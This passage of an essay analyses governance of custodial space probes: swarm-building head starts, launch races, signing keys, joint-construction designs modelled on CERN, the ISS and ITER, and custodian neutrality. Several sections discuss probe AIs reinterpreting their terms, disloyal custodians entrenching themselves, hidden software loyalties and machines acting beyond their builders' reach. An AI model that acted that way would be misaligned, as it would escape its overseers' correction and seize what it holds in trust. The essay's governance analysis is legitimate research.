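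Japan kept its mandate after leaving the League, and South Africa kept its mandate after the League dissolved. That is two of the 16 original trustees, or one in eight, if each mandate counts separately. Launching early to cover a century of deliberation would be worthwhile only if the added risk were no more than one in 55 million. The comparison is rough because neither case was a total loss, but a probe would have to be millions of times more reliable than these governments were.

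A probe's assigned duties could also lead it to act like a self-interested trustee. In the strategic trust, the duty to keep the peace became the reason for bases and weapons tests. Orders to guard a region could give a probe the same excuse to build. A probe may also have no interests of its own, but the people who build it will have theirs, just as the three governments wanted phosphate before they had a mandate.

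The trust may also outlast whoever supervises it. The League lasted 26 years, and the mandate for South West Africa was still causing disputes decades later. The judges could rule that supervision continued because another organisation did similar work. Custody terms for a galaxy would need to specify in advance who takes over if the institution meant to decide its ownership disappears.

The meaning of the terms can also change. In 1919 the League's founders wrote of "advanced nations" guiding others until they could stand alone. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that ideas such as the sacred trust were "by definition evolutionary", and interpreted them in light of a right to self-determination that had developed since. Most people today would consider that an improvement. A probe that kept strictly to the original wording could never make such a correction, but one that was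 free to reinterpret its terms could also conclude, as South Africa did, that a mandate was close to ownership.

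## How building and launching the probes gives control

The League of Nations gave most of its mandates to countries whose troops were already there. The builders of a launch system would have a similar head start in competing for other galaxies. Custody terms can deny them title, but they could still gain de facto control, which is the power to decide what happens to a region regardless of who holds title to it. They would have some of that power before any probe launched.

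### Industrial power before the first launch

Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe leaves the solar system at 80% of light speed. If it hit something instead of braking, it would release as much energy as 200 billion tonnes of TNT, about 4,000 times as much as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A launch laser could also be pointed at something nearby, which would be hard to do with a coilgun 40 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The power supply matters even more than the launcher, because a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light and turned a third of it into usable power would supply about six billion times as much as people use today.

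Forethought warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. Space law would do little to stop this. Haqq-Misra notes that the United States and Luxembourg already authorise space mining and deny that it counts as appropriation. On a strict reading, the Outer Space Treaty bans all weapons beyond Earth orbit, with a possible exception for equipment necessary for peaceful exploration. No precedent settles what counts as necessary, so a builder could argue that a launch laser qualifies. The treaty also lets states inspect one another's installations on celestial bodies, so a rival could ask to see the mines on Mercury, but arguably not the collectors, which orbit the Sun.

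A researcher in space governance describes the struggle for the long-term future as a three-stage competition, in which someone could win control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, then of the solar system through a Dyson swarm, then of the galaxy by reaching other stars first. The researcher guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the outcome, the second about 30% and the third almost none. The third matters so little because whoever controls the Sun's power can decide who leaves. For example, a group that set off for Alpha Centauri without a swarm might rely on lasers at home to push its craft and later slow it down. If a rival then took over the solar system, it could block the beam, and the craft would fly past the star.

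An early start matters a lot in the second stage, because every collector helps power the making of more. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which the model adapts, robots mine 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. When two competitors follow that growth curve in the model, a small head start gives the leader about five times as much energy as the follower after about 36 years. The leader's collecting area is about 80 times its starting size four years after its growth takes off, and about 150 times after five. A rival who first noticed a $500 million project at the four-year point would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

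The researcher thinks there is about a 20% chance that a builder could hide such a project, though not for long. Collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible edge-on, and the builder could pass them off as the power supply for an asteroid mine.

One commenter objected that machines able to build a swarm could also transform industry on Earth, so everyone who had them would start growing at once. Waiting even a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century, so the decisive gap would never open. Another suspected that Earth has so much room for growth that somebody would win there first. The researcher replied that a country lagging on Earth could still overtake the leader by investing heavily in space, but accepted that the second stage might not matter much. A third commenter compared today's space companies with a medieval blacksmith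 next to a modern battery factory, and argued that closing that gap would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

The dates are less well supported than the growth curve. The researcher expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to last 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked why, the researcher called the construction time a subjective opinion based partly on unpublished calculations. The commenter thought construction could be much shorter. A colony that doubled every month would grow 100-trillion-fold in about four years, enough to go from a million tonnes of equipment to the mass of Mercury.

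A long lead would still be just as valuable, even if these objections make it less likely. If industry doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the leader's industry 64 times larger than the follower's. The follower can close the gap once the leader runs out of sunlight or material, unless the leader uses its advantage to stop the follower from growing. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* describes one way to do that, in which a first mover leaves the Earth and then fills the orbits behind it with debris. This looks like a poor method, because rockets could carry tougher shielding, and the extra weight would be large but manageable. Better methods may exist, and armed forces have probably studied some of them as ways to stop ballistic missiles shortly after launch.

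A swarm a thousandth of the full size could launch the entire 30-gram fusion fleet in 250 days, so the builder would be ready to send the probes at about the time it became too strong for anyone to overrule. If claimants waited until then to negotiate the custody terms, the builder would no longer need their consent. They would have to agree on the terms, and preferably on joint construction, before the swarm began to grow.

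### Richer groups can send faster probes

Sandberg models a race for the universe between two groups that start from the same place. Each has a stock of mass *R*, and can turn any of it into probes or, with perfect efficiency, into energy. If a fraction *f* becomes probes and the rest becomes their energy of motion, then

$$(\gamma-1)fRc^2=(1-f)Rc^2 ,$$

which gives

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{f},\qquad v=c\sqrt{1-f^2} .$$

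*γ* is the factor by which a moving probe's clock runs slow. A group that turns half its stock into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed.

Suppose one group has twice the resources of the other, and both send the same number of equally heavy probes to the same galaxies. If the poorer group uses half its stock for probes, the richer one needs only a quarter of its own, and its probes travel at 97% of light speed. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, they arrive about 120 million years before the poorer group's probes. Sandberg concludes that the richer group takes everything, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

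The poorer group could give up half its targets and match the richer group's speed to the rest. It would have to keep its choice secret, because the richer group could shift its own resources in the same way and still win. The poorer group also has a reason to launch early and quietly. Otherwise, rational groups would wait until their technology had stopped improving, and the one with more resources would win. The richer group's advantage shrinks only when both fleets reach the top speed. It can then get more chances by sending more probes, but it cannot overtake.

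The model assumes that groups can turn matter into energy without waste, which nobody knows how to do. But the advantage of wealth does not depend on that assumption, because a group with more power can launch the same probe faster by any method. A builder that kept the launch system after sending out a custodial fleet could therefore improve it, launch a second fleet for itself, and take ownership of many of the galaxies before the custodial probes arrived.

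The launch plan could make this easier. Sandberg works out how to reach every galaxy in a sphere as soon as possible with a limited supply of energy. Each probe gets a speed proportional to the distance it has to cover, so that they all arrive at the same time. That would suit a single owner but would be a bad plan for a custodian with rivals, who could overtake the slower probes. A galaxy a tenth of the way to the edge would get a probe at a tenth of the top speed. If the edge is 16.5 billion light-years away and the top speed is close to the speed of light, a rival could wait almost 15 billion years, launch at top speed and still reach that galaxy first. A custodian would have to send every probe at close to the top speed, even to the nearest galaxies.

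### Choosing targets and launch order

Whoever operates the launcher also decides how many spare probes each galaxy gets. Armstrong and Sandberg's formula gives the number of probes needed for an average of one to arrive. If the operator sends that many and dust hits each probe independently, there is about a 37% chance that none arrives. Sending five times as many would cut this to less than 1%. The operator could send the minimum to some galaxies and many more to others, and nobody could easily prove that it wanted the first group to stay empty. It could later send its own fleet to any that did.

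A full swarm could launch the whole fusion fleet in six hours, so the order of launch would hardly matter. If the launches took 250 days, however, the operator could send probes to its preferred galaxies first and then stop. The agreement could prevent this by fixing the number of probes per galaxy in advance and drawing the launch order by lot.

### Writing the software and holding the keys

Even if everyone agreed on the custody terms and no programmer built in a hidden loyalty, the people who wrote the probes' software would still have a great deal of influence. Under the draft terms, a probe may use only what it "needs" and must obey a "valid decision". The programmers have to turn those words into tests that a machine can apply billions of years from now. If a decision is valid when a particular council approves it, anyone who captures the council gains control of the galaxies. If it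 takes a majority vote, the programmers have to specify who counts as a voter, including whether people who have moved to other stars by then do.

One team's choices would spread everywhere, because each probe passes its software on to its copies. Forethought sees this weakness in its proposal to put an AI enforcer on every probe. If the enforcers were identical, a single bug could compromise every colony. Using many designs avoids this but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

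Using several different probe designs helps custody more than it helps enforcement. Suppose that each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. A single design would carry a 1% chance of losing every galaxy. Ten designs that each held a tenth of the galaxies would carry a nearly 10% chance of losing at least a tenth, but almost no chance of losing them all. The average loss is 1% either way. An enforcer has to stop disasters that might spread from one star system to all the others, so a single flawed design could be fatal. A custodial fleet could usually tolerate losing a tenth of its galaxies, as long as the flawed probes did not attack the others. Dividing the galaxies among ten teams would also limit each team's influence to a tenth of them. The designs would have to be independent, though, and ten teams that borrowed from the same AI system might all make the same mistake.

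Control could also come from the ability to send the probes instructions after launch. A probe could recognise these instructions by a digital signature, which the sender makes with a secret key and the probe checks against a matching public key. Whoever held the secret key could redirect the whole fleet without owning any power plants. Builders who lost a war and surrendered the swarm might still control the galaxies if they had kept the key. A keyholder who liked the default rule could also veto every other outcome by sending nothing, because the region would then go to whoever that rule named.

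Forethought proposes that its enforcers accept rule changes from "legitimate authorities". It acknowledges that making the rules too hard to update would make an early mistake permanent, while making them too easy to update would let rogue actors rewrite them. Custody favours easier updates because its purpose is to await a later decision, but easier updates also make the keys more worth stealing.

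### Possession as a bargaining position

Under the draft terms, running a probe also gives nobody a larger say over title. But negotiators compare every offer with what they would have if the talks failed. In the simplest model of bargaining, each side gets what it would have without an agreement, plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

Suppose two claimants are negotiating over a region worth 100 units to either. If neither can use it without a deal, they split it 50–50. Now suppose one claimant controls the probes and could take 60 units without a deal, while the other would get nothing. An agreement then adds only 40 units, and dividing those equally makes the overall split 80–20. A treaty clause that disregards possession will not change this split unless it changes what the probes would do if talks failed. South Africa had a similar advantage in South West Africa, which it could keep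 controlling without an agreement.

The builder can gain even if the probes are neutral, as long as the other side is unsure of it. If both sides act as if there were a 50% chance that the probes would serve the builder, the builder's fallback is worth 30 units on average, and the split is 65–35 in its favor. Because it could gain from this doubt, the builder would have little reason to help others inspect the software. The other claimants would have to make inspection a condition of the launch, while they still had something to withhold.

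### Defence dominance protects good and bad custodians alike

A custodian is useful only if it can keep raiders out, possibly for billions of years. Distance would help. A laser in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would have to aim at the Milky Way using an image 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that changed course at random. Missiles can steer, but at 90% of light speed they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and a defender would only have to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, and the defender could see its exhaust plume for thousands of years.

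The researcher behind the three-stage model guesses that, in a conflict within a galaxy, a defender needs only a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. The defender has fuel and material close at hand and can rebuild. An attacker 100 light-years away cannot know what defences its weapons will meet, and has to wait 100 years after they hit to see whether they worked.

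Defenders would have less warning over shorter distances. A missile that leaves a star ten light-years away at 99% of light speed arrives only 37 days after the light from its launch. The essay *Colder War* argues that deterrence would fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes would be almost certain. The largest and most efficient structures might be the easiest to hit, because they could not dodge. Even the researcher expects attackers to have the advantage for about 20 years after a probe lands, until it has built a basic swarm.

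If defence does dominate, it also makes a disloyal custodian almost impossible to remove. With a five-to-one advantage for defenders, evicting a probe that had developed 1,000 stars would take the output of 5,000, and the people it had betrayed might have only the Sun. If attack dominates instead, they could evict the probe, but raiders could also evict a loyal one, so no ratio between attack and defence protects the rightful owner from both disloyal probes and raiders.

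The custody terms would make a loyal probe weaker than a disloyal one, because they limit how much it may build, while a disloyal probe could use everything in the galaxy to arm itself. Sandberg's race model also assumes that nobody can profitably invade a region, because its holder could threaten to burn up the resources first. A custodian with a duty to preserve the region could not make that threat without breaking its terms, but a disloyal one could use it against the owner.

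The best time to remove a bad custodian by force would be the first 20 years or so after it landed. A second probe could act as a check if it arrived within that time. To arrive that close together after a flight of five billion years, two probes launched separately would have to match their average speeds to within four parts in a billion, so it would be better for them to travel together.

### When the launcher loses control too

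Distance protects a custodian but also cuts it off from its builders. Some writers on space settlement argue that no government in the solar system could rule colonies beyond the nearest few stars. Haqq-Misra says more cautiously that communication delays may force some autonomy on interstellar missions. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what would happen if police pursued criminals through space or a powerful group tried to restrain weaker ones. They conclude that the weaker side would most likely flee at a large fraction of light speed, or that groups would expand en masse to claim as many resources as they could. Because the universe is expanding, a group that settles far enough away can be permanently beyond its pursuers' reach.

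A government that wanted to keep control might therefore send out machines to collect material and bring it home instead of founding colonies. Transport would use up much of the material, but the government could decide directly how to use the rest. The method would not work for most reachable galaxies, because nothing sent there could make the return trip. Shipments from nearer galaxy groups would take millions or billions of years to arrive.

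Greed thus gives builders little reason to cheat over distant galaxies, although they could still profit from the Sun and nearby stars. Conviction is a more serious motive. Builders who wanted to fill the universe with a particular religion or kind of society would need only software that kept to their values after contact ended. They could do without shipments or even news. The lack of any distant government would help them, because nobody could later reverse their choice.

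If the software departed from those values, the builders would lose too. A probe that began to interpret its instructions differently would control its region in practice, and its builders could not evict it any more easily than anyone else could. Even a selfish builder therefore has some reason to accept limits on what a probe can decide for itself.

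## Building the launch system jointly

Claimants who fear that one builder will control the probes could insist on building the launch system together, with each partner supplying something the others need. Governments have shared large machines before, though mainly to save money and pool expertise. Partners can share a machine's cost, the knowledge of how to build it, and the power to decide when it runs. Sharing the cost does little to limit any one partner's control, since a country can pay a small part of the bill and still be the only one able to turn the machine on. Sharing knowledge can make launches harder to control, because every partner that learns to build the machine can build another at home. To keep any one party from controlling the probes, the partners would have to ensure that no one can launch alone.

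### CERN's common laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, builds and runs its accelerators itself under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Members contribute according to their average national income over the latest three years with available figures. Each has one vote regardless of how much it contributes, but normally loses it if it owes more than two years' contributions. Most decisions need a simple majority, and new programmes need two-thirds of all members. Staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so partners gain little from it that they could use against one another.

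CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Russian institutes had worked on all four large experiments at its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, though Russia was an observer, not a member. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. CERN (2023) then announced that it would let its five-year agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, but would continue to work with Russian scientists employed elsewhere. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) notes a controversial exception for one nuclear-physics laboratory.

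CERN could break with Russia because Russia had no vote there and controlled nothing the accelerator needed to run. Even a full member can lose its place by a two-thirds vote if it fails to meet its obligations. A common laboratory protects the group well against one partner, but that partner has little protection if the others decide to remove it.

### Mutual dependence on the space station

The partners in the International Space Station are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that counts as one partner. Under their 1998 agreement, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner owns the parts it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them. A partner earns the right to use the station by contributing to it, and may barter or sell its share. Partners are to keep cash payments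 between them to a minimum. Europe, for example, built two connecting modules for NASA in return for the launch of its own laboratory.

The United States manages the station as a whole, but cannot easily run it alone. Under the agreement, the United States and Russia both provide transport and the main communications networks. Russian thrusters have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar arrays supply much of the electricity used on the Russian side. Partners normally share the data they need to connect their parts safely, but can restrict the use of detailed designs.

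Ferrazzani and Farand (2014), in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, praised this legal structure eight years before its hardest test. In July 2022, with Western sanctions in force, the head of Russia's space agency said Russia would leave the station after 2024. Russia stayed, and it and the United States kept flying each other's crew members. According to Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station*, Russia has now committed to the station until at least 2028 and the other partners until 2030. Mutual dependence probably helped keep Russia in the partnership, but Russia also had no other station for its cosmonauts.

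Dependence between partners can become one-sided. After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft until an American company began carrying crews in 2020, and by then a seat cost about $90 million. Each side has been working to need the other less. NASA has used American cargo ships to raise the International Space Station's orbit, and Russia plans a station of its own.

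China is not a partner. The agreement requires every partner's consent before an outsider may use the station, and since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. Members of Congress cited espionage and human rights as reasons for the law. China has crewed its own station since 2021, and the partners have no say in how it is run. If a joint launch project left out a country that could build its own swarm, the project's safeguards would not bind that country.

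### ITER's parts from seven members

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. The founding agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), lets members contribute finished parts as well as cash. Members must agree unanimously on major decisions, such as the total budget. On most others, they seek consensus and, if that fails, hold a vote weighted by their contributions.

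The ITER agreement requires a member that invents something while working on the project to license it to the others free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. The licences continue even after a country leaves.

ITER is over budget and behind schedule. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that planners first expected it to cost €5.9 billion and start work in 2016, but by 2016 the estimate was about €20 billion. The European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that a revised plan had moved the start of research to 2035 and the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The plan also helped raise the estimated cost of Europe's contribution alone to €25.8 billion. Europe pays for about 45% of construction, according to Science Business's *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

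Parts are harder to fit together when different countries make them. Europe and South Korea made the nine sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and in 2022 ITER found that the edges of some sectors did not match the design and needed repair. Nobody can say how much of the overall delay comes from dividing the work, because the reactor would have been difficult for one country to build too. Assembly has recently gone faster. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine sections almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed in November 2026, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side.

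ITER could not remove Russia as CERN did, because there is "no provision for expulsion of a member state", according to a White House spokesperson quoted by Ambrose for the American Physical Society. Russia also supplied a ring-shaped magnet that had taken over eight years to make. A senior Russian scientist at ITER said the reactor would not work without it (Euronews, 2022). Sanctions on Russian ships delayed the magnet but did not end Russia's part in the project. Relying on each partner's contribution can stop a strong partner from pushing out a weak one, but it can also protect a partner that has started a war.

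| Project | Who pays | Who gets the knowledge | Who could run it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Members, by national income | Everyone, through publication | The organisation, but no member acting through it |
| Space station | Each partner, for its own parts | Partners share connections, but can restrict designs | Nobody easily, while Russia supplies thrust and America power |
| ITER | Members, in parts and cash | All members, through free research licences | Nobody during construction, but possibly the host once it is complete |

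ITER's members have leverage over one another mainly while they still have parts to deliver. Once the reactor is complete, a member that made a magnet cannot easily take it back, and the reactor will be in France. Partners in a launch system would keep their leverage because they would need one another every time it ran.

### A design for seven partners

Giving each of seven partners an equal share of the swarm and launcher would hardly limit any of them. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a full swarm could launch the 30-gram fusion fleet in six hours, so a partner with a seventh of it and a launcher of its own would need only 42 hours. Dividing the coilgun's track works no better. The energy a probe gains is proportional to the length of the track, so if one partner switched off its seventh, the probe's launch speed would fall only from 80% to 77% of light speed. With half the track off,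 it would reach 66%.

The partners should therefore divide the jobs. The design below gives no partner more than two of them.

| Job | Partners that share it | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying power from the swarm | A, B, C | Any two |
| Building and loading the probes | D, E, F | Any two |
| Tracking galaxies and aiming | A, D, G | Any two |
| Running the launcher | B, C, E, G | Any three |

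Each collector would send power to the launcher only while control units from two of its three partners agreed. A launch needs nine places filled, and no partner can fill more than two, so at least five of the seven must take part. If any one partner leaves, the other six can still run everything.

Splitting manufacture between the partners would reinforce this. Each partner's factories would make only the parts for its own jobs, and no factory would hold a complete set of designs. The factories would have to be in space, because the parts would be far too heavy to ship from Earth. A swarm that caught all of the Sun's light at Mercury's distance would need about 42 million billion collectors of one square kilometre each, and even one-gram chips for them all would weigh 42 billion tonnes.

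Self-replicating industry weakens this safeguard considerably. ITER depended on Russia's magnet because nobody could quickly replace eight years of specialised work. A factory that can build copies of itself from raw rock could probably make another partner's parts too, once it had the designs. The partners would then depend on one another only as long as they kept their designs and control codes secret.

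Five partners should also have to consent to each launch. Suppose each partner has a 90% chance of approving a launch that meets the agreed terms, and a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize the galaxies. If these chances are independent, the number of partners who must consent has the following effects.

| Consents needed | Chance that a proper launch passes | Chance that captured partners could launch |
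|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 1 in 370 |
| 5 of 7 | 97% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 6 of 7 | 85% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 7 of 7 | 48% | 1 in 10 million |

The percentages are illustrative, and their exact values matter less than alliances between partners. If three of the seven always acted together, the chance of a captured launch under the five-vote rule would rise from 1 in 5,700 to about 1 in 190. The partners should therefore include real rivals, and rivals should share each job.

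People could not approve every probe separately, because sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies within six hours means launching about 70,000 a second. The partners would instead approve a complete list of targets, the number of probes for each, and the exact software the probes carry. Each partner's own computers would then check every probe against the list and would not carry out their part of the launch if it did not match. Launching slowly would be wise. Over 250 days, the rate would fall to about 70 a second, and the partners would have time to stop if they found a mistake.

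Mixed inspection teams would look for hidden factories and diverted material, and would need the power to halt work. Each team could include people from at least three partners and from a country that has no factories of its own. ITER offers two partial models. Its central organisation can run a field team in each member's territory, and every two years its council appoints an independent assessor with full access to staff and records. But both arrangements exist to manage the project, and the assessor judges how well ITER is run rather than whether a member is cheating.

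The inspectors would also have to work fast. Suppose the joint project has stopped growing and a partner secretly diverts industry equal to 1% of the project's. If the diverted industry doubled every month, it could match the project in under seven months. Building the probes jointly also does not verify the AI inside each one, which is a separate and harder job.

Partners should pay according to national income and have equal votes, as CERN's members do. If votes followed contributions, as they do for many decisions at ITER, the richest partner could buy control. Countries without a space industry could share one of the seven places, as the European governments do on the International Space Station.

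### When a partner leaves

A space station partner can leave on a year's notice, but if Canada leaves, it must let the United States keep using its equipment. Canada must also hand over drawings, software, spare parts and tools, and the United States must pay for what it receives. ITER members other than the host could give notice only after ten years, and a country that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

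A launch system would need to apply Canada's rule to every partner. If each partner owned what it had supplied, as on the station, one that left could take its collectors and use them to power a private launcher. The joint organisation should own all the hardware. A partner that leaves should receive money, and should have to shut down its factories on the day it gives notice, because at one doubling a month a single working factory could become 4,096 within a year.

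If one of the seven partners left, the other six could keep the system running, but a second departure might stop it. In 14 of the 21 possible pairs, the two partners share a job that needs at least one of them, so the system could stop if both left. The organisation would therefore have to assign a replacement as soon as one partner left.

The partners should also be able to expel a member, which ITER cannot do. Requiring five votes for expulsion would match CERN's two-thirds rule. The agreement should require five consents for a launch however many of the original seven partners remain, so that a majority cannot expel its critics and then launch with fewer consents.

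### Copying the launcher at home

ITER's generous licences suit a project whose members all want to build fusion reactors. In ITER's *Fusion world*, the head of Russia's ITER agency says Russia is basing its national programme on the project. That is a success for ITER, but in a launch project the same outcome would give one partner a private launch system.

The station's approach is safer. Partners would share what they need to connect their equipment and keep the manufacturing designs to themselves. But an inspector who cannot read a design may miss a switch hidden in it. The partners most need to check the probe, so all seven should see its full design. They could restrict the designs for the collectors and launcher, letting inspectors study them at a guarded site without taking copies away.

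This would only slow copying. Engineers change jobs, spies steal designs, and AI systems may be able to work out a launcher from published physics. China, which had no access to the International Space Station, built its own station. Each partner would also have to promise not to build a second swarm, and the agreement would have to let the others take strong action while a copy was still small. The inspectors could watch the mines on Mercury and look for collectors around the Sun, which would be hard to hide for long.

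Letting outsiders join later would reduce their temptation to build a launch system alone. CERN charges late joiners a special contribution towards what earlier members have already spent, and uses the money to reduce those members' payments. But it admits new members only by unanimous vote. A launch project should let five partners admit a newcomer, so that one hostile government could not shut out a rival and push it into building alone. The new partner would need a share of the jobs, and the organisation would have to require consent from more partners to keep the same protection.

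### Deadlock

ITER's members could deadlock over finishing the project. Their council endorsed the revised schedule in 2024 as a working plan but did not formally approve it. That plan runs to 2059, but the ITER agreement expires in 2042 and can be extended by at most ten years. All seven members would have to ratify an amendment to complete the plan, so any one of them could refuse or ask for something in return.

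Under the five-vote rule, no single partner could block a launch, but three could still do so by voting against it. Some pairs of partners could also block a launch by refusing to do their jobs after losing the vote. The agreement should treat such a refusal as a breach and let the organisation give those jobs to willing partners.

Deadlock does much less harm here than in most joint projects. ITER's start has slipped by 19 years. If a launch slipped by as much, about 60 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would move out of reach. That loss would be well worth accepting to keep one party from taking them all. High thresholds are therefore more attractive here than they would be for an organisation that had to respond to emergencies.

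The larger danger is that a frustrated majority stops waiting. Four partners who wanted to launch could fall one vote short for decades while controlling most of the solar system's industry. If the agreement let the threshold drop to four after a fixed time, they would have little reason to compromise before then, and the chance of a captured launch would rise about fifteenfold. A better option is to let them launch to the regions that five partners agree on and leave the rest for later votes. If that failed, the four might pool their designs and build a second launcher, and the other three would have to act before it grew too large to stop.

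## What makes a custodian neutral

Partners who share a launch system still have to agree on what the probes will do after they land, and none of them would knowingly launch a custodian that favoured a rival. They would all ask for a neutral one, but they could mean three different things. A custodian is neutral in aim if it does not want any particular claimant to win. It is neutral in procedure if every claimant can petition it, inspect it and take part in the decision on the same terms. It is neutral in effect if its actions leave every claimant's prospects unchanged.

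Political philosophers developed these distinctions for governments. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports John Rawls's view that no state can satisfy all three at once, and that neutrality of effect is "undoubtedly impossible" because institutions such as schools always tilt the social climate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. People who want to launch in trust cannot set it aside so easily, because their promise that a probe's presence will not improve any claimant's chances is a promise about effects.

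Requiring only that a custodian have neutral aims would allow a lot of bias. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether a religion is true but make the majority's religion official to strengthen the state's authority. A custodian could similarly side with the largest group of claimants just to keep the peace.

### A galaxy with two claimants

Suppose settlers and preservationists claim the same galaxy. The settlers want to use it as soon as a probe lands, and the preservationists want it left as it is. Over the next 10 billion years, the settlers gain 10 points for each billion years the galaxy is used, and the preservationists gain 10 for each billion years it is not. If a fair coin decided between them on the day of landing, each side could expect 50 points.

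Now suppose the galaxy spends two billion years in custody before the coin toss. The custodian prefers neither side, gives both an equal hearing and lets nobody use the galaxy in the meantime. The preservationists can expect 60 points, 20 from the wait and half of the remaining 80. The settlers can expect only 40. Each further billion years of talks moves five more points from the settlers to the preservationists, so the preservationists have a reason to keep talking.

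The custodian could try to correct this by letting the settlers use half the galaxy during the wait. But if the preservationists place no value on a region once someone has used it, they can expect only 30 points, while the settlers can expect 50. Opening a quarter of the galaxy would treat both sides equally, at 45 points each, but leave them worse off than a coin toss on the day of landing. To arrive at a quarter, the custodian would also have to know how long the talks will last and how much each side cares, and both sides would have a reason to exaggerate.

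Patient settlers, who care only about how much they can eventually do with the galaxy, would lose less than these figures suggest. They would hardly mind the wait if Ord is right that an owner could do without the wasted starlight. Settlers who wanted to move in during their own lifetimes would lose everything. The strictest preservationists would lose once the probe took apart a single asteroid.

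Whether custody harms a given side also depends on what would have happened without it. Patten defines neutrality of effect relative to such a baseline. If the settlers would otherwise have won a race to the galaxy, two billion years of custody followed by a coin toss cuts their expected points from 100 to 40 and raises the preservationists' from 0 to 60. If nobody would have gone there, the same custody raises the settlers' expected points from 0 to 40 and cuts the preservationists' from 100 to 60.

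A custodian therefore cannot be completely neutral in its effects, but claimants might still accept one with a small, known bias. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that staying out of a dispute helps the stronger side, but that neutrality comes in degrees and approximating it is still worthwhile.

### A default rule is an allocation

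The draft custody terms include a default rule in case no valid decision arrives. Leaving the rule out would still be a choice, because a probe with no default would keep holding the galaxy, as the preservationists want. A probe that shut itself down would leave the galaxy to whoever came next.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superhuman AI whose main job would be to keep the peace. A commenter on the essay argues that if the AI rules out war as a last resort, everyone will want to know what replaces it when talks fail. On Earth, people could fall back on existing property rights, but unclaimed space has none, so they might have to settle the hardest questions at the start.

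Claimants would also bargain with the default in mind. The table shows what the settlers and preservationists could expect if they had 100 points to divide and split the gains from a deal equally. It assumes that in a race the settlers would take 70 points, the preservationists would save 10, and 20 would be wasted.

| Default rule | Settlers' points if talks fail | Preservationists' points if talks fail | Expected settlement | Who can afford to stall |
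|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 50–50 | Neither side more than the other |
| Preservation for ever | 0 | 100 | None | Preservationists |
| Decision by the probe's AI, at even odds | 50 | 50 | 50–50 | Whoever expects the AI to agree with them |
| Release to whoever arrives | 70 | 10 | 80–20 | Settlers |

Equal division protects claimants who would do badly in a contest. Stronger claimants might also accept it if asked early enough. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with two great powers that each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, while the loser keeps one. If every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000. Both would prefer the even split until one side's chance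 of winning rose above about 92%, when that side would refuse. The default rule therefore has to be settled while the outcome is still uncertain, even though the purpose of custody is to decide ownership later.

With preservation for ever as the default, the settlers' only hope would be to buy the preservationists out with something outside the galaxy.

Letting the probe's AI decide would favour whoever had most influence over its values, so claimants would fight over its training before the launch. They could also become overconfident. If each side believed there was a 70% chance that the AI would agree with it, each would hold out for at least 70 of the 100 points being divided, and no division could satisfy both. The night-watchman essay suggests that an AI could settle unclear cases by simulating an agreed panel of people and adopting their conclusion, or by working out a fair bargain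 between the world's powers in proportion to their strength. On a probe, the second method might apply the balance of power at launch to a galaxy billions of years later.

Releasing a galaxy to whoever arrives favours the claimants with the fastest ships and the most industry, who would have little reason to settle the question of ownership. Forethought warns that when an agreement is about to expire, its parties may race for the strongest position. The draft terms let anyone visit, so a claimant could have a fleet waiting inside the galaxy on the last day of custody.

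A lottery might work better than any of these. If the probe gave the whole galaxy to a claimant chosen at random, each of two claimants would get half on average, as under equal division, but cautious claimants would be much keener to reach a deal before the draw. On Forethought's figures, either power would accept anything over 100 units out of 10,000 to avoid it. The lottery would still favour claimants who do not mind risk, because a group that valued every extra galaxy as much as the first could hold out for better terms than a group that mainly wanted to avoid ending up with nothing.

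### Three ways to build a neutral custodian

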